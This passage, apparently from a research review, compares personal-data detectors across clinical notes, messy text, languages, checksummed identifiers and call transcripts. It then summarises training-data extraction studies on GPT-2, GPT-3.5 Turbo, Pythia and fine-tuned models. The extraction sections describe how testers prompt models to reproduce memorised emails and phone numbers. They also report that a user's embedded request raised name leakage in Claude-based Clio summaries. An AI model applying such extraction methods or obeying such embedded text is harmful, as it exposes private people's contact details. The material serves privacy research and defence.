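*A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) tested several detectors on real and synthetic text, using the same scoring program for both. The real text is 1,307 nursing notes from intensive care, with surrogates in place of the patients' details. The synthetic text is 1,051 clinical search queries written by GPT-4o. A detection counts as a match if it overlaps a labelled span at all.

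| Detector | Recall, notes | Precision, notes | Recall, queries | Precision, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deid (rules) | 97.3% | 72.6% | 85.9% | 94.7% |
| Philter (rules) | 91.5% | 6.7% | 96.7% | 93.6% |
| Stanford/Penn (clinical tagger) | 96.1% | 63.6% | 99.7% | 97.7% |
| GLiNER | 76.8% | 11.1% | 99.2% | 70.7% |
| Privacy Filter | 32.9% | 59.2% | 70.2% | 96.7% |
| Patterns and Gemma 4 | 96.5% | 83.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

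Every detector has lower precision on the notes than on the queries. This can happen even when a detector makes fewer mistakes per page on the notes, because they contain less personal data (889 items, compared with 2,976 in the much shorter queries). GLiNER masked 2.5% of the harmless text in the notes and 13.3% in the queries, but its precision is still far lower on the notes.

Rarity cannot explain the lower recall on the real text. GLiNER missed fewer than one item in 100 in the queries and almost one in four in the notes. Privacy Filter missed two thirds of the items in the notes, perhaps partly because it has no category for hospitals. Deid is the only detector in the table with higher recall on the real text, but its developers built it on these notes and used an early version to help label them.

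The last row is Burkin's own tool, which combines patterns with a language model that runs on a single graphics card. An AI assistant wrote the examples in the model's prompt, basing them on items the tool had missed in other notes from the same collection. The competing tools ran without tuning. In a trial on those other notes, the patterns alone found 26% of the personal data and Gemma 4 alone found 96%. When asked to check its own findings, Gemma 4 rejected about a quarter of the real items, and precision rose by only three points.

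Burkin found the same problem with Presidio's settings as in the tutoring transcripts. With every recognizer on and a clinical tagger added, precision was 4.9%. Turning off spaCy's general tagger and the recognizers for web addresses and US licences raised precision to 55.0% and lowered recall by only two points.

### What carries over to chatbot answers

None of these studies tested text that a chatbot wrote for a user. Many of the misses in real text come from hurried writing or workplace conventions, such as names without capitals, in-house abbreviations and four-digit phone extensions. Chatbot answers are tidier, so a detector's recall on them may be closer to its recall on synthetic text, much of which also comes from language models. This would not hold if a user pasted in a nurse's notes and the chatbot's summary kept the shorthand.

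Findings about false alarms in real text probably carry over better to chatbot output. Chatbots write a lot of code and worked arithmetic, which contain the same kinds of text that detectors mistake for personal data in the Pile and the tutoring sessions.

Fictional people could cause more detection errors in chatbot answers than in any of these collections. In the tutoring sessions, the closest comparison to chatbot answers, Gemini 3 Pro raised far fewer false alarms on names than Presidio but missed more of the real personal data in the mathematical passages.

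Developers can find the worst recognizers with little effort by reading a few hundred flagged answers. Whether to turn one off depends on what the chatbot is for. A chatbot that tutors mathematics hardly needs a date recognizer, but without one, a chatbot that summarizes medical records would let patients' dates of birth through.

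## Stress tests across languages, scripts and formats

Chatbots answer in dozens of languages and summarize phone calls, scanned letters and hurried messages as well as tidy documents. But most of the tests described so far used English text with numbers in their usual form. A stress test changes the text, such as its punctuation or language, and measures which types of personal data a detector then misses.

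### Messy English text

Zafar and Nowaczyk ran spaCy's tagger, Presidio and the small language model Qwen2.5-3B on 100 clean texts and 560 messy ones. The messy texts come in seven kinds, including text without punctuation, chatty messages, abbreviations, typing errors and sentences that mix two languages. For each kind, they wrote eight templates and filled each one ten times with invented details. A detection counted if it overlapped the right item and had the right type. The table gives recall on the clean texts, then on the messy ones.

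| Type | Presidio | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Social security numbers | 100% → 100% | 100% → 92.2% |
| IP addresses | 100% → 100% | 100% → 86.3% |
| Dates of birth | 100% → 100% | 100% → 98.9% |
| Email addresses | 100% → 95.2% | 100% → 93.8% |
| Phone numbers | 80.0% → 76.3% | 100% → 100% |
| Card numbers | 90.0% → 70.0% | 100% → 54.3% |
| Names | 96.7% → 95.1% | 73.3% → 77.7% |
| Places | 72.5% → 45.7% | 93.8% → 47.1% |
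| Street addresses | not tested | 100% → 98.1% |

Presidio keeps finding social security numbers because its pattern ignores the words around them. It misses card numbers with odd spacing or missing separators, phone numbers with an extension, and email addresses written out, as in "eugenewalker at example dot com". It has perfect recall on dates of birth, but it also marks loose numbers such as 6574 as dates, and about half of its detections of this type are wrong.

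Every detector performs worst on places, where spaCy and Presidio have identical recall. Part of the drop comes from the test itself, because the program that filled in the templates made up town names such as "Salaston" and "Kellieborough", which cannot have been in any tagger's training data. It also produced "East David", which spaCy labels as a person. Real towns are probably easier to detect.

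Qwen has the best F1 on the messy texts, 0.848 against 0.762 for Presidio and 0.691 for spaCy, although each detector is scored only on the types it covers. Its lead is largest on texts with typing errors. Many of its misses would be harmless in a filter that masks every type. For example, it often marks a city as part of a street address, which counts as a missed place but would still mask the city. It also labels some card numbers as social security numbers, and a short program could correct many of these by checking the digits. Social security numbers have nine digits, but one of the mislabeled numbers, 4788861015819951, has 16 and passes the Luhn check for card numbers.

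Other failures would expose people under any rule. Qwen returned nothing for "lmao yeah so Daniel Singh was like just email me at xhill@example.org". It also missed more than a fifth of the names in both sets. Zafar and Nowaczyk conclude that even the best of the three leaves 21.3% of personal data undetected. For a filter that masks everything it detects, the mislabelled cards and absorbed cities make this figure too high, but the lenient matching makes it too low.

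The templates limit what the test can show. Qwen found more of the names in the messy texts than in the clean ones, so the choice of sentences may matter as much as the messiness. Ten texts from one template are nearly identical, so a single awkward sentence can make a detector fail on all ten. Vats and colleagues, who designed REDACT to combine languages and formats systematically, criticise templated text for the same lack of variety. Qwen2.5-3B is also far smaller than the models that large chatbot companies run, so its errors are weak evidence of how those models would perform.

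Zafar and Nowaczyk recommend running all three kinds of detector and merging the results, but they did not test this combination. It should miss less than any single detector but raise more false alarms.

### Where the clue stands

A number often looks like personal data only because of a nearby phrase such as "my home landline". De Bourcy and colleagues tested how much their tagger, Privacy Filter, depends on such clues. They had GPT models write about 1,200 English texts with the clue directly before the value, a similar number with the clue directly after it, and 1,200 that contain only the value.

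| Type | Recall, clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 100% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Names | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Account numbers | 100% | 91.6% | 79.7% |
| Web addresses | 94.2% | 87.2% | 83.5% |
| Phone numbers | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Dates | 89.4% | 49.6% | 22.0% |
| Passwords and keys | 70.8% | 41.6% | 36.1% |
| Addresses | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| All types | 86.3% | 70.5% | 58.4% |

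Moving the clue from before a phone number to after it lowers Privacy Filter's recall by 34 percentage points and its precision from 95.1% to 86.9%. Privacy Filter can use the words on both sides, but it may still rely more on those to the left because it started out as a text generator.

Whether the texts without a clue contain personal data depends on the definition. Nothing connects a bare "442 222 47571" with a private person, and Privacy Filter's phone category covers only private people's numbers. Many such strings would not count under the written definitions that Hsu and Berlin used for their relabelling either. The low recall on addresses is harder to justify, because it is only 41.4% even when the text indicates that an address follows, and the model card gives no explanation.

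In another 178 texts, the clue is misleading. One describes a date and time as "a cheese-aging batch code", and another describes a gift card number as a sequence of dice rolls. Privacy Filter found 68.7% of these items. De Bourcy and colleagues count the rest as misses, but Hsu and Berlin's rules follow the text's description of a number and would leave some of them unlabelled. That approach fails when a model describes a number incorrectly, as Meta's assistant did with a private phone number.

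Clues can also be far from the value. In one kind of test text, a user says early on that "marigold" will refer to an electricity account number, and much later gives the number for "marigold". Recall falls as the distance grows. De Bourcy and colleagues think the training data contained too few such cases, but the model's design also sets a limit that more training could not remove. Privacy Filter accepts texts of 128,000 tokens, but its eight layers each reach only 128 tokens, so nothing more than 1,024 tokens away can affect a label.

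### Spacing, line breaks and spelled-out numbers

De Bourcy and colleagues also varied how the value is written. They call the variants adversarial, but most occur when no one is trying to evade a filter. Text copied from a PDF can have line breaks and stray spaces inside a value, callers read numbers out digit by digit, and people write "[dot]" in an email address to avoid spam.

| Variation | Texts | Precision | Recall |
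|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual spacing | 270 | 69.9% | 63.1% |
| Similar-looking characters | 247 | 82.4% | 90.7% |
| Line breaks inside the value | 219 | 45.3% | 81.2% |
| Digits written as words | 156 | 71.5% | 67.4% |
| Letters spelled as "charlie", "oscar" | 115 | 27.3% | 69.4% |
| "[dot]" and similar | 85 | 56.1% | 97.6% |
| Short names such as "J. Lin" | 24 | 88.5% | 95.8% |

Spacing between digits lowers recall the most. A simple fix is to join separated digits before searching for patterns, but this also joins numbers that do not belong together.

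The low precision with line breaks is less serious than it looks. In one example, the breaks split the web address of a personal profile into five lines. Privacy Filter marked the two lines containing the person's name, but labeled them as names instead of parts of a web address. These marks count as false alarms, but masking the marked text would still hide who the person is. With spelled-out letters, the model similarly mistakes "charlie" and "oscar" for people.

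Distorted text of this kind also lowers scores in a medical setting. *Meddies-PII* (Le, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on 5,100 synthetic documents in 17 languages. Two thirds of the documents combine four or five distortions, such as scanning errors, partial masking and digits read aloud. Privacy Filter's exact-span F1 was 0.540 on this set, compared with an average of 0.658 on 15 other test sets. The researchers' own tagger scored 0.878, but they had trained it on documents from the same generator. The other three detectors scored lower than Privacy Filter.

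### Two opposite results for Arabic and Cyrillic

De Bourcy and colleagues report an F1 of 0.878 for Privacy Filter in Arabic and 0.895 in Russian. Uppala reports 0.04 for Arabic and 0.03 for Cyrillic and advises against using the model for non-Latin scripts. Most of the gap in scores comes from differences between the two evaluation tasks.

OpenAI's figures come from synthetic texts that contain many types of private details. Uppala's cover only people's names in MultiCoNER v2, a collection of Wikipedia sentences for testing general named entity recognition. Uppala's two scores are for Persian, which uses a form of the Arabic script, and Ukrainian, which uses Cyrillic. *SemEval-2023 Task 2* (Fetahu, Kar and colleagues, 2023) lists both among the collection's 12 languages, which do not include Arabic or Russian.

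The people in the collection are artists, athletes, clerics, politicians, scientists and sports managers. Privacy Filter was trained to mark private people, so by its own rules it is often right to leave these names unmarked, but the test counts each omission as a miss. Uppala argues that a mismatch between entity types cannot explain the low scores, because the comparison uses only names of people. But that restriction does not remove the difference between public figures and private people such as customers.

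The sentences also give detectors few clues. *MultiCoNER v2* (2023), which introduced the collection, describes leaving out sentences longer than 128 characters so that little context remains. Fetahu and colleagues add that the developers lowercased all words and removed punctuation. Lowercasing removes a strong clue in Ukrainian and English, but it cannot explain the Persian score, since Persian has no capital letters.

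Uppala's other results on the same collection help to separate the effect of the task from that of the script. Privacy Filter scored only 0.397 in English and 0.05 in Italian, although its F1 in Italian is 0.921 on the personal data in PII-Masking-300k. Since Italian uses the Latin script and scored about as low as Persian (0.04), these results give no reason to attribute the low Persian score to the Arabic script. It is unclear why the model does so much better in English than in Italian.

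A longer version of the study, *Evaluating OpenAI's Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026), covers 42 test sets instead of 32, and 22 languages instead of 14. It repeats the two low scores and also reports that XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual tagger, scores higher than Privacy Filter on general name recognition in all 13 Indic and non-Latin languages, though a tagger trained to mark every name has an advantage in that task too.

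OpenAI's high scores also call for some caution because they combine all types of personal data. An email address or a row of digits can look the same in an Arabic text as in an English one, so results for Arabic names could be much weaker than the overall F1 of 0.878. GPT models also wrote the texts, so the texts may be more regular than real ones.

OpenAI's other multilingual test and the exact-span results of Le and colleagues show larger differences between languages. A dash means no result.

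| Language | F1, OpenAI's synthetic texts | Recall with clue before, OpenAI | Exact-span F1, Le and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 95.6% | 0.745 |
| Portuguese | 0.933 | 76.0% | 0.756 |
| Indonesian | 0.887 | 71.8% | 0.664 |
| Turkish | 0.867 | 71.5% | – |
| Arabic | 0.878 | 71.9% | – |
| Russian | 0.895 | 79.3% | – |
| Hindi | 0.886 | 79.0% | – |
| Mandarin Chinese | 0.917 | 78.6% | 0.572 |
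| Japanese | 0.881 | 75.8% | 0.549 |
| Korean | 0.895 | 82.1% | 0.554 |

When a clear clue comes before the value, Privacy Filter misses about 4% of the items in English and between 18% and 29% in the other languages tested. Script does not explain the gap. The filter does no better on Turkish and Indonesian, which use the Latin alphabet, than on Arabic, and it does better on Russian, Hindi and Chinese than on Portuguese. The size of the gap is uncertain because the model card gives recall on what appear to be the same English texts as 95.6% in one place and 86.3% in another. Even using the lower figure, recall is higher in English than in any other language tested.

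Le and colleagues, who make a rival detector, used OpenPII 1.5M, a newer synthetic collection from AI4Privacy. On this collection, the three East Asian languages score clearly lower than the nine that use the Latin alphabet, which range from 0.634 to 0.794. Exact scoring may add to the difference because Korean, for instance, attaches grammatical particles to names, so a detector can find the name and still mark one character too many. GLiNER2's score drops even more, from 0.687 in English to 0.322 in Korean.

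These results suggest that Privacy Filter is noticeably weaker outside English but still works in other scripts. Neither source gives a usable figure for names in Arabic or Russian text.

A developer can also train a detector for a specific language. In Uppala's experiments, XLM-RoBERTa needed about 100 labelled examples to outperform an untuned Privacy Filter on customer support messages in French, German and Spanish. It needed about 500 on synthetic English text and about 1,000 on medical text. The trained model labelled each word only as personal data or not, without identifying the type. Like Jha's tagger, it may have gained part of its advantage from learning the collection's labelling conventions. Uppala did not test this approach on non-Latin scripts.

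### National identifiers and their checksums

Names and addresses vary with language, but identity numbers vary with country, so pattern matchers need separate rules for each one.

Many countries build a check into the number. Belgium's has 11 digits, as in the fictional 85.07.30-033.28:

1. The first six digits are the date of birth, here 30 July 1985.
2. The next three are a serial number.
3. The last two are 97 minus the remainder when the first nine digits are divided by 97. Here 850730033 leaves a remainder of 69, and 97 − 69 = 28.

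For people born since 2000, the calculation puts a 2 in front of the nine digits. About one in 97 random 11-digit strings passes this check, compared with one in ten for a single check digit like the one on a bank card. Requiring a valid date removes many more. India's Aadhaar number has 12 digits, and the last is a check digit that catches any single wrong digit and any swap of two neighbouring digits. US social security numbers have no check digit, so a matcher must rely on the excluded ranges and on context.

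Letting through a number that fails its check is often harmless, but a Belgian number with a copying error in its last digits would still reveal the person's date of birth.

Checksums can also put detectors that verify them at a disadvantage in tests on synthetic data. The Swiss-style number in the AI4Privacy data, 756.0754.6599.08, is an example. Swiss numbers use the same check as grocery barcodes. The first 12 digits are multiplied alternately by 1 and 3, and the last digit must bring the sum of the results to a multiple of ten. Here the first 12 digits give 113, so the last digit should be 7, but it is 8. A matcher that applies the check would ignore the number, which counts as a miss under the original labels.

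Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection*, built a hybrid called RECAP with separate patterns for 13 locales, each a combination of language and country. It works in three steps:

1. Patterns find formatted identifiers, while GPT-4o looks for names, addresses, usernames and passwords.
2. When several patterns match the same digits, GPT-4o reads the context and chooses one type.
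3. A program removes items that lie inside longer, more important ones. GPT-4o then checks short numbers, such as ages and card security codes, against the sentences on either side.

Average exact-span F1 rose from 0.511 after the first step to 0.585 after the second and 0.657 after the third. In the Hindi texts, the last step cut false alarms from 479 to 102 and lost no correct detections overall. Short numbers that match almost anything therefore caused most of the errors there, and context resolved them.

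| Locale | Name tagger | GPT-4o alone | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, Belgium | 0.284 | 0.617 | 0.834 |
| Dutch, Netherlands | 0.263 | 0.508 | 0.625 |
| Swedish, Sweden | 0.689 | 0.512 | 0.703 |
| Hindi, India | 0.209 | 0.641 | 0.696 |
| Polish, Poland | 0.261 | 0.487 | 0.602 |
| Vietnamese, Vietnam | 0.694 | 0.481 | 0.571 |
| Arabic, United Arab Emirates | 0.309 | 0.531 | 0.567 |
| Average of all 13 | 0.360 | 0.558 | 0.657 |

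RECAP has higher average recall than GPT-4o alone (60.5% against 43.7%) but lower precision (72.9% against 79.5%). For an output filter, finding more items is probably worth the extra false alarms, but RECAP still misses or misplaces about four items in ten.

The Vietnamese tagger's score is higher than RECAP's but not directly comparable, because the tagger was scored on 242 items and RECAP on 2,250. The taggers detect only general types such as people, places and organizations, while RECAP covers more than 300 types. Comparing RECAP with GPT-4o is fairer, since both had to detect all of those types.

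The two Dutch rows differ by 0.21, about as much as many pairs of different languages do. The Belgian sample has only 45 texts, so the difference may be partly due to chance, but national formats could easily matter as much as the language. A developer in Antwerp therefore can't tell from a detector's list of supported languages whether it will recognise a Belgian identity number. The personal data in all the texts is synthetic, and the test used only one language model, which newer models have since surpassed.

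### Conversations and call transcripts

Speech recognition changes both language and format. *DialogPII* (Roller, Czehmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set of synthetic conversations, including emergency calls, therapy sessions and police reports, with 147 in each of 11 languages. A language model wrote them in English and adapted them to other countries, then people corrected the results. The researchers also turned every conversation into speech and back into text.

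In one English police report, a French tourist's passport number becomes "one nine fr one two three four five six seven". The Paris postcode 75002 becomes "75,002", which a pattern for five digits in a row would not match.

Roller and colleagues trained one multilingual tagger on the written conversations and another on the transcripts. When any overlap with the right type counted as correct, average F1 fell from 0.893 on written text to 0.855 on transcripts. When spans had to match exactly, it fell from 0.868 to 0.818. These losses are moderate, but the second tagger was trained on transcripts with the same kinds of errors, so a detector trained only on written text would probably lose more.

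The tagger did worst in Arabic and Hindi. Its F1 for detecting personal data in written text, regardless of its type, was 0.829 in Arabic and 0.881 in Hindi, against 0.951 in English. Problems with the labels may be part of the reason. When a program transferred the labels from written text to transcripts, it flagged about 15% of the Hindi labels and 14% of the Arabic ones for human review, about twice the average. Translation had also left some labels with English boundaries that did not fit Arabic words.

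The researchers then labelled ten real phone calls between friends and relatives, five in English and five in German. The tagger trained on written conversations scored 0.719 in English and 0.760 in German. When detections counted even if the type was wrong, the scores rose to 0.850 and 0.858. Ten calls are a small sample, but they suggest that a filter masking every type would lose much less performance on real speech than one that treats types differently.

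### Whose names detectors miss

A detector with a low average miss rate still protects people unequally if its misses fall mostly on certain names. *In the Name of Fairness* (2023) compared how well detectors remove names from clinical records and found systematic differences between demographic groups. The paper used broad categories of race and gender and recommends further training to reduce the gaps.

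Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, studied a linguistic cause instead. They collected about 12,000 real but mostly uncommon names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, an organization, a disease, a mineral or a bacterium. Albanir, a rare Brazilian name, resembles Albania, and Adomite resembles the mineral adamite. They put each name into short texts that would also make sense if the word were not a name, such as one about finding "traces of Adomite at the work site". For comparison, they used 200 of the most common first names in the United States.

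| Detector | Recall, common US names | Ambiguous names | Mineral-like names only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.6% | 86% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 99.1% | 84% | 38% |
| Flair (a tagger) | 96.5% | 83% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | 81% | 47% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 99.6% | 80% | 61% |
| PrivateAI (commercial) | 99.5% | 72% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 97.4% | 72% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 98.1% | 69% | 10% |

Larger models do not always do better, since GPT-5 does worse than the smaller GPT-5-mini. Newer generations have generally found more of these names, so current models may do better than those in the table. Adding an example with the name "Italys" to the prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 78% to 95%, but the example closely resembled the test texts.

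The texts are hard for people too. In a survey, 204 volunteers recognised 66% of a selection of difficult names and 97% of ordinary ones, and they mistook 40% of the names of real places, minerals and other non-human things for people's names. In a normal document, a title or surname would often show that a name belongs to a person. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of how often a filter would miss a name like Albanir in practice, but they show that detecting someone with such a name depends much more on context than detecting someone called Alice.

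The type of mistake also matters. Models often labelled names that resemble company names as organizations, so a filter that masks organizations would still hide them. They tended to miss mineral-like names entirely, so those names would stay visible whichever entity types the filter masks.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether a language model omits names from its summaries when told to. They ran the published instructions for Anthropic's Clio, which uses Claude to summarize user conversations, on simulated conversations in which a user asks for help rephrasing a text. Ambiguous names appeared in 3.9% of the summaries. When the user also asked the assistant to keep the name intact "even if it looks like a typo", the share rose to 18.2%. For the common names it stayed at 7.6%, mostly because of names such as Austin and Virginia that are also places.

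Users worried about the spelling of an unusual name could easily write such a sentence, so people whose names are hardest to recognise may also be the most likely to trigger this error. A tagger may still miss their names, but it does not follow instructions in the text it checks.

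## Extraction experiments: how often memorized personal data appears in outputs

The more often a model reproduces memorized personal data, the more often an output filter has to stop it. Researchers estimate how often a model does this by running extraction experiments, in which they prompt the model, search its output for personal data, and check whether each string they find was in the training text.

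### What the prompt contains

Suppose a web page in the training data says "For bookings, call Dana Whitlock on 901-555-0143". Luo and colleagues distinguish three ways to test whether a model has memorized the number. In verbatim extraction, the tester prompts the model with the text directly before the number on the page. In associative extraction, the tester gives a linked detail, such as Whitlock's name, and asks for her number. In generic-prompt extraction, the tester asks for phone numbers without naming anyone.

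Verbatim extraction requires most of the original document, so it mainly matters when someone has a redacted copy and wants to fill the gaps. Associative extraction resembles a user looking someone up. Generic-prompt extraction most closely resembles a stranger's phone number appearing in an answer for no apparent reason.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated 600,000 short texts with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They ranked the texts by how likely each was to contain memorized material and checked 1,800 of the top candidates by hand, with OpenAI's help. They found memorized text in 604 (33.5%), of which 46 named individuals outside news stories and 32 gave contact details, half for businesses and half for private people. These figures show that a model can reproduce private contact details, but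 they don't measure how often it does, because the researchers checked only 0.3% of the texts, selected as likely to contain memorized material.

In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) measured how much personal data models produced and how much of it was real. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on three collections, had each model generate about four million tokens from an empty prompt, and ran taggers on the output. They ignored anything that the original GPT-2 also produced, such as the names of famous people. The table shows the results for GPT-2 Large.

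| Training text | Share of marked strings that were in the training text | Share of the training text's personal data that came out |
|---|---|---|
| European court rulings | 30% | 23% |
| Emails from the company Enron | 35% | 7% |
| Reviews of doctors and clinics | 14% | 14% |

The share of real strings fell as the model generated more text. For the court rulings, it fell from 50% after 500,000 tokens to 30% after four million. Strings that appeared twice as often in the training text appeared in the output about twice as often. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the model, reduced the share extracted from the rulings to 3%.

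Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model then used in ChatGPT. They first asked it to repeat a few random words and continue. Only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it produced belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the web. They then found a kind of prompt that made the model abandon its usual chat style and reproduce far more training text.

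They searched 15,000 of these provoked outputs for personal data, using patterns and a language model, and looked up what they found in nine terabytes of web text. At least some of the personal data was in that collection for 16.9% of all the outputs, and for 85.8% of the outputs with strings that looked like personal data. In the rest of that second group, the model may have invented the strings or copied them from pages that the collection lacks. It probably copied some of them, because a manual web search of 494 outputs found copied text in 150, while the collection contained a match for only 70.

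The 16.9% describes outputs that researchers had deliberately provoked, so it does not indicate how often ordinary users saw memorized personal data.

### The Pythia experiment

*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* tests verbatim extraction of the 483 items that the researchers had confirmed by hand when auditing their patterns on the Pile. The models are from the Pythia family, which was trained on the Pile, so every item was in the training data. For each item, the researchers gave the model up to 80 of the preceding tokens and took its most probable continuation. The table shows how often the continuation contained the exact item.

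| Model size (parameters) | Email addresses | IP addresses | US phone numbers | US phone numbers with +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.3% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 410 million | 8.4% | 7.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 1 billion | 12.6% | 7.9% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.4 billion | 16.4% | 11.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 2.8 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 6.9 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 3.3% | 4.9% |

Across all types of personal data, the largest model reproduced 13.6% of the items and the smallest 2.7%. Judging by the percentages, the test had 214 email addresses, 127 IP addresses and 142 phone numbers. The largest model therefore reproduced 42 email addresses but only six phone numbers, too few to show whether larger models memorize more phone numbers.

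The 13.6% also depends on the mix of data types in the test. Email addresses make up 44% of the test items but, by the researchers' estimate, about 73% of the personal data in the Pile. Weighting the results by the estimated share of each type would raise the overall rate to about 18%.

The study also gives partial credit, based on how many characters would have to change to turn the model's answer into the real item. Given only ten tokens of preceding text, the 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 0.34 on average, where 1 is an exact match. This is weak evidence of memorization, because any answer ending in "@gmail.com" earns credit against any real Gmail address. The models also produced the right area code about five times as often as the full phone number, but a model can often infer an area code from the name of a town.

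### Measuring what the prompt gives away

A model can also produce an exact match without having memorized the data, especially when an email address is based on its owner's name. Luo and colleagues therefore measure how much of the answer is already in the prompt.

Their measure first converts everything to lower case and removes spaces and punctuation. For a phone number, it finds the longest run of the number's digits that also appears in the prompt and divides the length of that run by the length of the number. For an email address, it does the same with the letters and digits before the @ sign and then with the domain, leaving out endings such as ".com". It combines the two results in proportion to length:

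overlap = (L × a + D × b) / (L + D)

L and D are the lengths of the two parts, and a and b are the fractions of each part that appear in the prompt as one unbroken run.

Suppose the prompt is "name: Dana Whitlock, email:" and her address consists of her first name, a dot and her last name at gmail.com.

1. The prompt becomes "namedanawhitlockemail".
2. The first part of the address becomes "danawhitlock". All 12 letters are in the prompt, so a is 1.
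3. The domain becomes "gmail". The prompt contains "mail", as part of the word "email", so b is 4/5, or 0.8.
4. The overlap is (12 × 1 + 5 × 0.8) / 17 = 0.94.

If the part before the @ sign were instead a ten-character nickname that shared only single letters with the prompt, the overlap would be (10 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.8) / 15 = 0.33. A model that got this address right would be much more likely to have memorized it.

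Luo and colleagues tested whether models would reproduce about 49,000 email addresses and as many phone numbers verbatim, in 32 languages, when given the 100 tokens of preceding text. Their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. Average overlap with the prompt was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for the rest, compared with 0.85 and 0.18 for phone numbers. Many of the correct phone numbers differed by only a digit or two from a fax number or extension in the prompt. For email addresses with an overlap below 0.5, the hit rate was close to zero.

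The model could have memorized even a predictable address, so high overlap alone does not prove that it guessed. But at the same level of overlap, it completed addresses from outside its training data about as often as those it had seen, so memorization added little to its success. A few email addresses were exceptions, including a Belarusian one that the model reproduced with an overlap of zero.

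Associative prompts produced even fewer matches. The largest model got 172 email addresses right in about 292,500 attempts (0.06%), and 143 of the 172 were Gmail addresses. It got phone numbers right only for Russian entries where the email address in the prompt contained the number's digits.

### How far the two studies conflict

The Pythia rate for email addresses, 19.6%, and the much lower 1.08% both count every exact match, including those that the prompt gave away, so controlling for overlap does not explain the difference. The control affects only how many of the matches should be attributed to memorization. Nobody has applied it to the Pythia items, so the 13.6% includes an unknown number of correct guesses.

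Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-J, another model with the Pile as its training corpus, which allows a closer comparison:

| Model | Training corpus | Email addresses tested | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | The Pile | 214 from many sources | 19.6% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | The Pile | About 35,000 from the Enron emails | 0.95% |
| Luo and colleagues' largest, 13 billion | mC4, multilingual web text | About 49,000 in 32 languages | 1.08% |

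Pythia and GPT-J are similar in size and have the same training corpus, yet their rates differ by a factor of 20. Language does not explain the gap, since the 13-billion-parameter model reproduced only 1.05% of the English addresses. The choice of addresses probably matters most. The Pythia items come from all parts of the Pile, which includes a lot of computer code, where a programmer's address may appear at the top of hundreds of files. Some prompts may also have contained the full address. Luo and colleagues kept only web passages with an email address, a phone number and one clearly associated name, and such contact details may be repeated less often.

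In a follow-up, *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed one obvious cue by choosing prompts that contained no other email address. They trained a standard model with 1.1 billion parameters on the Enron emails and tested 3,000 addresses. This time they counted an address as extractable if the model had at least an even chance of producing it within 10,000 attempts. By that measure, 213 addresses (7.1%) and five of 3,000 phone numbers were extractable.

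This definition is far looser than requiring the most probable continuation to match, because an even chance of a match within 10,000 attempts requires a chance of only about one in 14,400 on each attempt. The prompts could also still contain the person's name. A diffusion model of the same size, which fills in blanks in several steps instead of writing from left to right, had only 16 extractable addresses.

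In both original studies, exact reproduction was rare for phone numbers and more common for email addresses. The studies disagree about how much of this is memorization rather than guessing. The evidence for guessing is better because it includes addresses that were not in the model's training data.

### Whether a correct guess is less harmful

An email address that the model guesses can bring its owner unwanted mail, as a memorized one can, but it usually gives the person asking very little new information. Anyone can try a first and last name at gmail.com, and the model's answer doesn't confirm that the address is right. In the associative tests, more than 99.9% of attempts failed. A wrong guess can also reach a different person with the same name.

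A memorized phone number is worse for its owner than a guessed email address, because the person asking could hardly have worked out the number. Developers can remove a phone number from the training data, but this does not stop a model from guessing a predictable email address. An output filter can mask the address whether the model memorized or guessed it, since the string is the same.

### Models trained on private records

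Companies often train a general model further on their own documents, a step called fine-tuning. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when personal data appears only in the documents the model reads, not in the answers it learns to write. One task was to draft follow-up plans from 26,306 German hospital letters.

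The researchers prompted the models with the 50 tokens before each item. They also ran the test on the original model, Llama 3.2 1B, which had not been trained on the letters and so could only guess. The table gives the number of correct items.

| Type | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 1 | 1 |
| Dates | 1,339 | 1,342 |
| Postcodes | 775 | 30 |
| Addresses | 33 | 2 |
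| Other | 0 | 3 |
| All | 2,148 (0.93%) | 1,378 (0.60%) |

The original model, shown in the first column, got even more items right than the 1,378 matches, which would otherwise look like a serious leak of patient data. Dates in a hospital letter are often close together, and many patients live near the hospital, so dates and postcodes are easy to guess. On synthetic financial documents, the share of correct items rose only from 10.0% to 11.3%. Those documents often repeat stock values such as "John Doe", which helps explain why the original model did so well.

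Fine-tuning had some effect on names. When the prompt included the first letter of the name, correct answers rose from 25 before fine-tuning to an average of 46 over five training runs. One run with 91 raised the average, while the other four had between 29 and 36. In two larger models, correct names without the extra letter fell after fine-tuning, from 13 to 8 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 51 to 40 for Gemma 3 12B.

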